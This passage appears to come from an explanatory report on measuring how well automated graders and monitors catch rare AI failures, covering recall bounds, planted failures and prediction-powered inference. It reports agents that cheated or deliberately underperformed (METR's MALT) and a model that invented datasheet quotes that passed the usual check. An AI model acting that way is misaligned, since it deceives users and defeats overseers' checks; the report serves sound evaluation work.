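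If the checked flags include no real failures, the rule of three must be adjusted for the grader's recall $r$, the share of real failures it flags. The upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests becomes $3/(rn)$. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes about 60 records with a perfect grader, 75 with a recall of 80% and 120 with a recall of 50%.

As with a monitor's low-scoring requests, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged answers to learn what the grader missed. If they read 1,000 and find nothing dangerous, the grader could still have missed about 300 failures. To show that recall is at least 50%, they would have to rule out ten or more misses, which would mean reading about 26,000 unflagged answers without finding a dangerous one.

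With that many answers to read, the reviewers' mistakes matter. If they wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless answers dangerous, they will report about 26 failures that don't exist. A second person should recheck every failure found among the unflagged answers, preferably without knowing the first person's verdict.

### How many real failures it takes to measure recall

Only real failures provide information about recall. If a grader catches 9 of 10 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 100 failures and a recall of 85%, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 failures, which means reading around 1,000 records if 10% contain a failure, or a million answers at the chatbot's rate of 1 in 10,000.

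To save work, they aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark. They then weighted the results as in stratified sampling, which made a large difference to the recall of the GPT-5.4 scanners:

| Flaw in the benchmark | Caught among reviewed records | Recall after weighting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get the answer without doing the task | 52 of 62 | 70% | 58–84% |
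| Unclear answer format | 14 of 20 | 25% | 13–51% |
| Answer easy to guess | 18 of 19 | 93% | 80–100% |
| Broken tools | 9 of 10 | 74% | 42–100% |

The scanner for unclear formats seemed to catch 70% of the flaws, but only because reviewers had read a much larger share of the flagged records than of the unflagged ones. Weighting the results to correct for this gives a better estimate of 25%. None of the four samples contained as many as 100 real flaws, even though these flaws were far more common than a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

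The true recalls may be even lower. Reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree. Mohl and colleagues also acknowledge that people can miss flaws in long records.

Two different models can catch more cases of a flaw than one. For the first flaw in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone had a recall of 42%, and counting a flag from either model raised recall to 75%. The false-alarm rate also rose, to 20%, so people would have to check many more flags.

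### Planting failures

When real failures are scarce, testers can create their own and see how many the grader catches. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, had no verified examples for checking its monitors, so it built a collection of agent runs called MALT (METR, 2025). It includes runs in which agents cheated or deliberately underperformed without being asked, runs in which their prompts told them to, and runs confirmed to be harmless.

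*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) shows what planted failures can and can't establish. Ye and Lin tested agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. During development, one model had given correct values without opening the datasheet and invented the text it claimed to quote. The usual check compares the value with the datasheet, so it counted these answers as successes.

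Ye and Lin then built a detector that uses only the log of the agent's tool calls. It flags a correct answer if the agent never opened a section of the datasheet or never used the search or table tools to check what it found. To test the detector, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 values. They withheld the tools for opening sections in one run and the tools for checking in the other, and set the final answer to a correct value in both. The detector caught all 50 of these planted failures, and the usual check caught none.

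Both results were certain in advance, because the usual check couldn't flag a correct value and the detector looked for exactly the tool calls that the researchers had made impossible. Ye and Lin acknowledge this and say that the detector's recall on other hidden failures is unknown. For example, an agent that uses every tool properly on the wrong datasheet would pass both of the detector's rules.

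The false-alarm result was more informative. The detector flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct answers, which suggests a false-alarm rate below 1.4% by the rule of three. But these were repeated runs of three models on the same 25 values. Ye and Lin calculate that the bound rises to 4% if each combination of model and value counts as one test, and to about 11% if each value does.

Planted failures are often easier to spot than natural ones. The people who plant them usually have a particular kind in mind, which may be the kind they built the grader to catch. They also tend to make the failure obvious so that nobody can dispute the label. Mohl and colleagues tried planting flaws by giving agents access to the correct solution, but the agents often ignored it and did the task honestly. When the researchers told agents to announce that they had the answer, or to run a forbidden web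 search, the scanners almost always noticed. An agent that cheats on its own initiative has no reason to announce it, and Mohl and colleagues considered these planted cases much less realistic.

Suppose the clinic's grader catches every planted failure but only 30% of natural ones. If people confirm nine of its flags, the tester will estimate that there are nine dangerous answers when there are about 30. Catching planted failures is therefore only weak evidence that a grader is good, although missing them is strong evidence that it is bad.

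Someone who hasn't seen the grader's instructions should write the planted failures, including subtle ones, and the tester should mix them with ordinary answers. Real failures from earlier models are usually more realistic, but they have a similar bias because they include only failures that somebody noticed.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a grader's labels on every answer and human labels on a random sample. Let $\bar y$ be the share of the sample that people call failures, $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ the share of the sample that the grader flags, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ the share it flags overall. The estimate of the failure rate is

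$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the grader's overall rate plus the average difference between the human and machine labels. With $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the grader. A version called PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that should give the most precise estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a bad grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't invalidate it, provided the grader wasn't trained on the data being analysed.

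When failures are rare, though, even a good grader may hardly help. In the chatbot example, the grader and a perfect human reviewer would disagree on 101 of every 100,000 answers, about ten times the number of failures. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance of the estimate would be about ten times as large as without the grader. The best $\lambda$, about 0.08, reduces the number of human labels needed by only 7%.

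Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate together with the grader's recall and false-alarm rate. They use the human labels to find a plausible range for each error rate, then choose the values within those ranges that best fit all the data. This reduced the squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were few.

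But those labels have to include some failures. A random sample of 2,000 chatbot answers has an 82% chance of containing no dangerous ones. If it contains none, the method's starting assumption would limit the estimate of recall to between 12.5% and 87.5%, which excludes the true value of 90%. If the grader raised two false alarms in the sample, the range for its false-alarm rate would be about 0.06% to 0.25%. Even with recall fixed at 90%, that range allows any failure rate from zero to about 53 per 100,000.

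The grader is much more useful for deciding which answers people should read. If people read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, only the grader's misses add uncertainty. Those are a tenth as common as failures, so the tester needs roughly a tenth as many labels for the same precision. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) similarly recommends using a language model to guide which comments people label, but basing the final result on the human labels. It found that language models' mistakes in labelling online conversations followed patterns in the data, so correcting for average error rates did not remove the bias.

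Going further and letting a model choose among the remaining cases can produce false confidence. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested this on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. They revealed the true labels of 2.5% of the transactions, repeated each method 1,000 times and counted how often its 95% confidence interval contained the true fraud rate:

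| How the method chose transactions to label | Intervals containing the true rate |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the model's predictions | 92.1% |
| At random, with prediction-powered inference | 92.1% |
| Guided by the model (three methods) | 63.4%, 64.6% and 82.0% |

The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods were less likely to select them. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without these frauds gave estimates that were too low and understated the uncertainty. Each guided method had spread half of its selection probability evenly over the transactions, so even a large random share doesn't make the usual confidence interval reliable when the sample contains only a handful of failures.

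Intervals can also be too narrow because the labelled cases are related. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals calculated as if frames from the same broadcast were independent contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of trials. Replies from the same conversation could cause the same problem, so the tester should treat each conversation as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

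For the chatbot, the safest interval runs from the number of confirmed flags to that number plus an exact upper bound on the failures the grader missed. If people confirm nine flags, then read 10,000 random unflagged answers and find nothing dangerous, the grader could have missed up to 28 failures, so the tester can report that the test contained between 9 and 37 dangerous answers.
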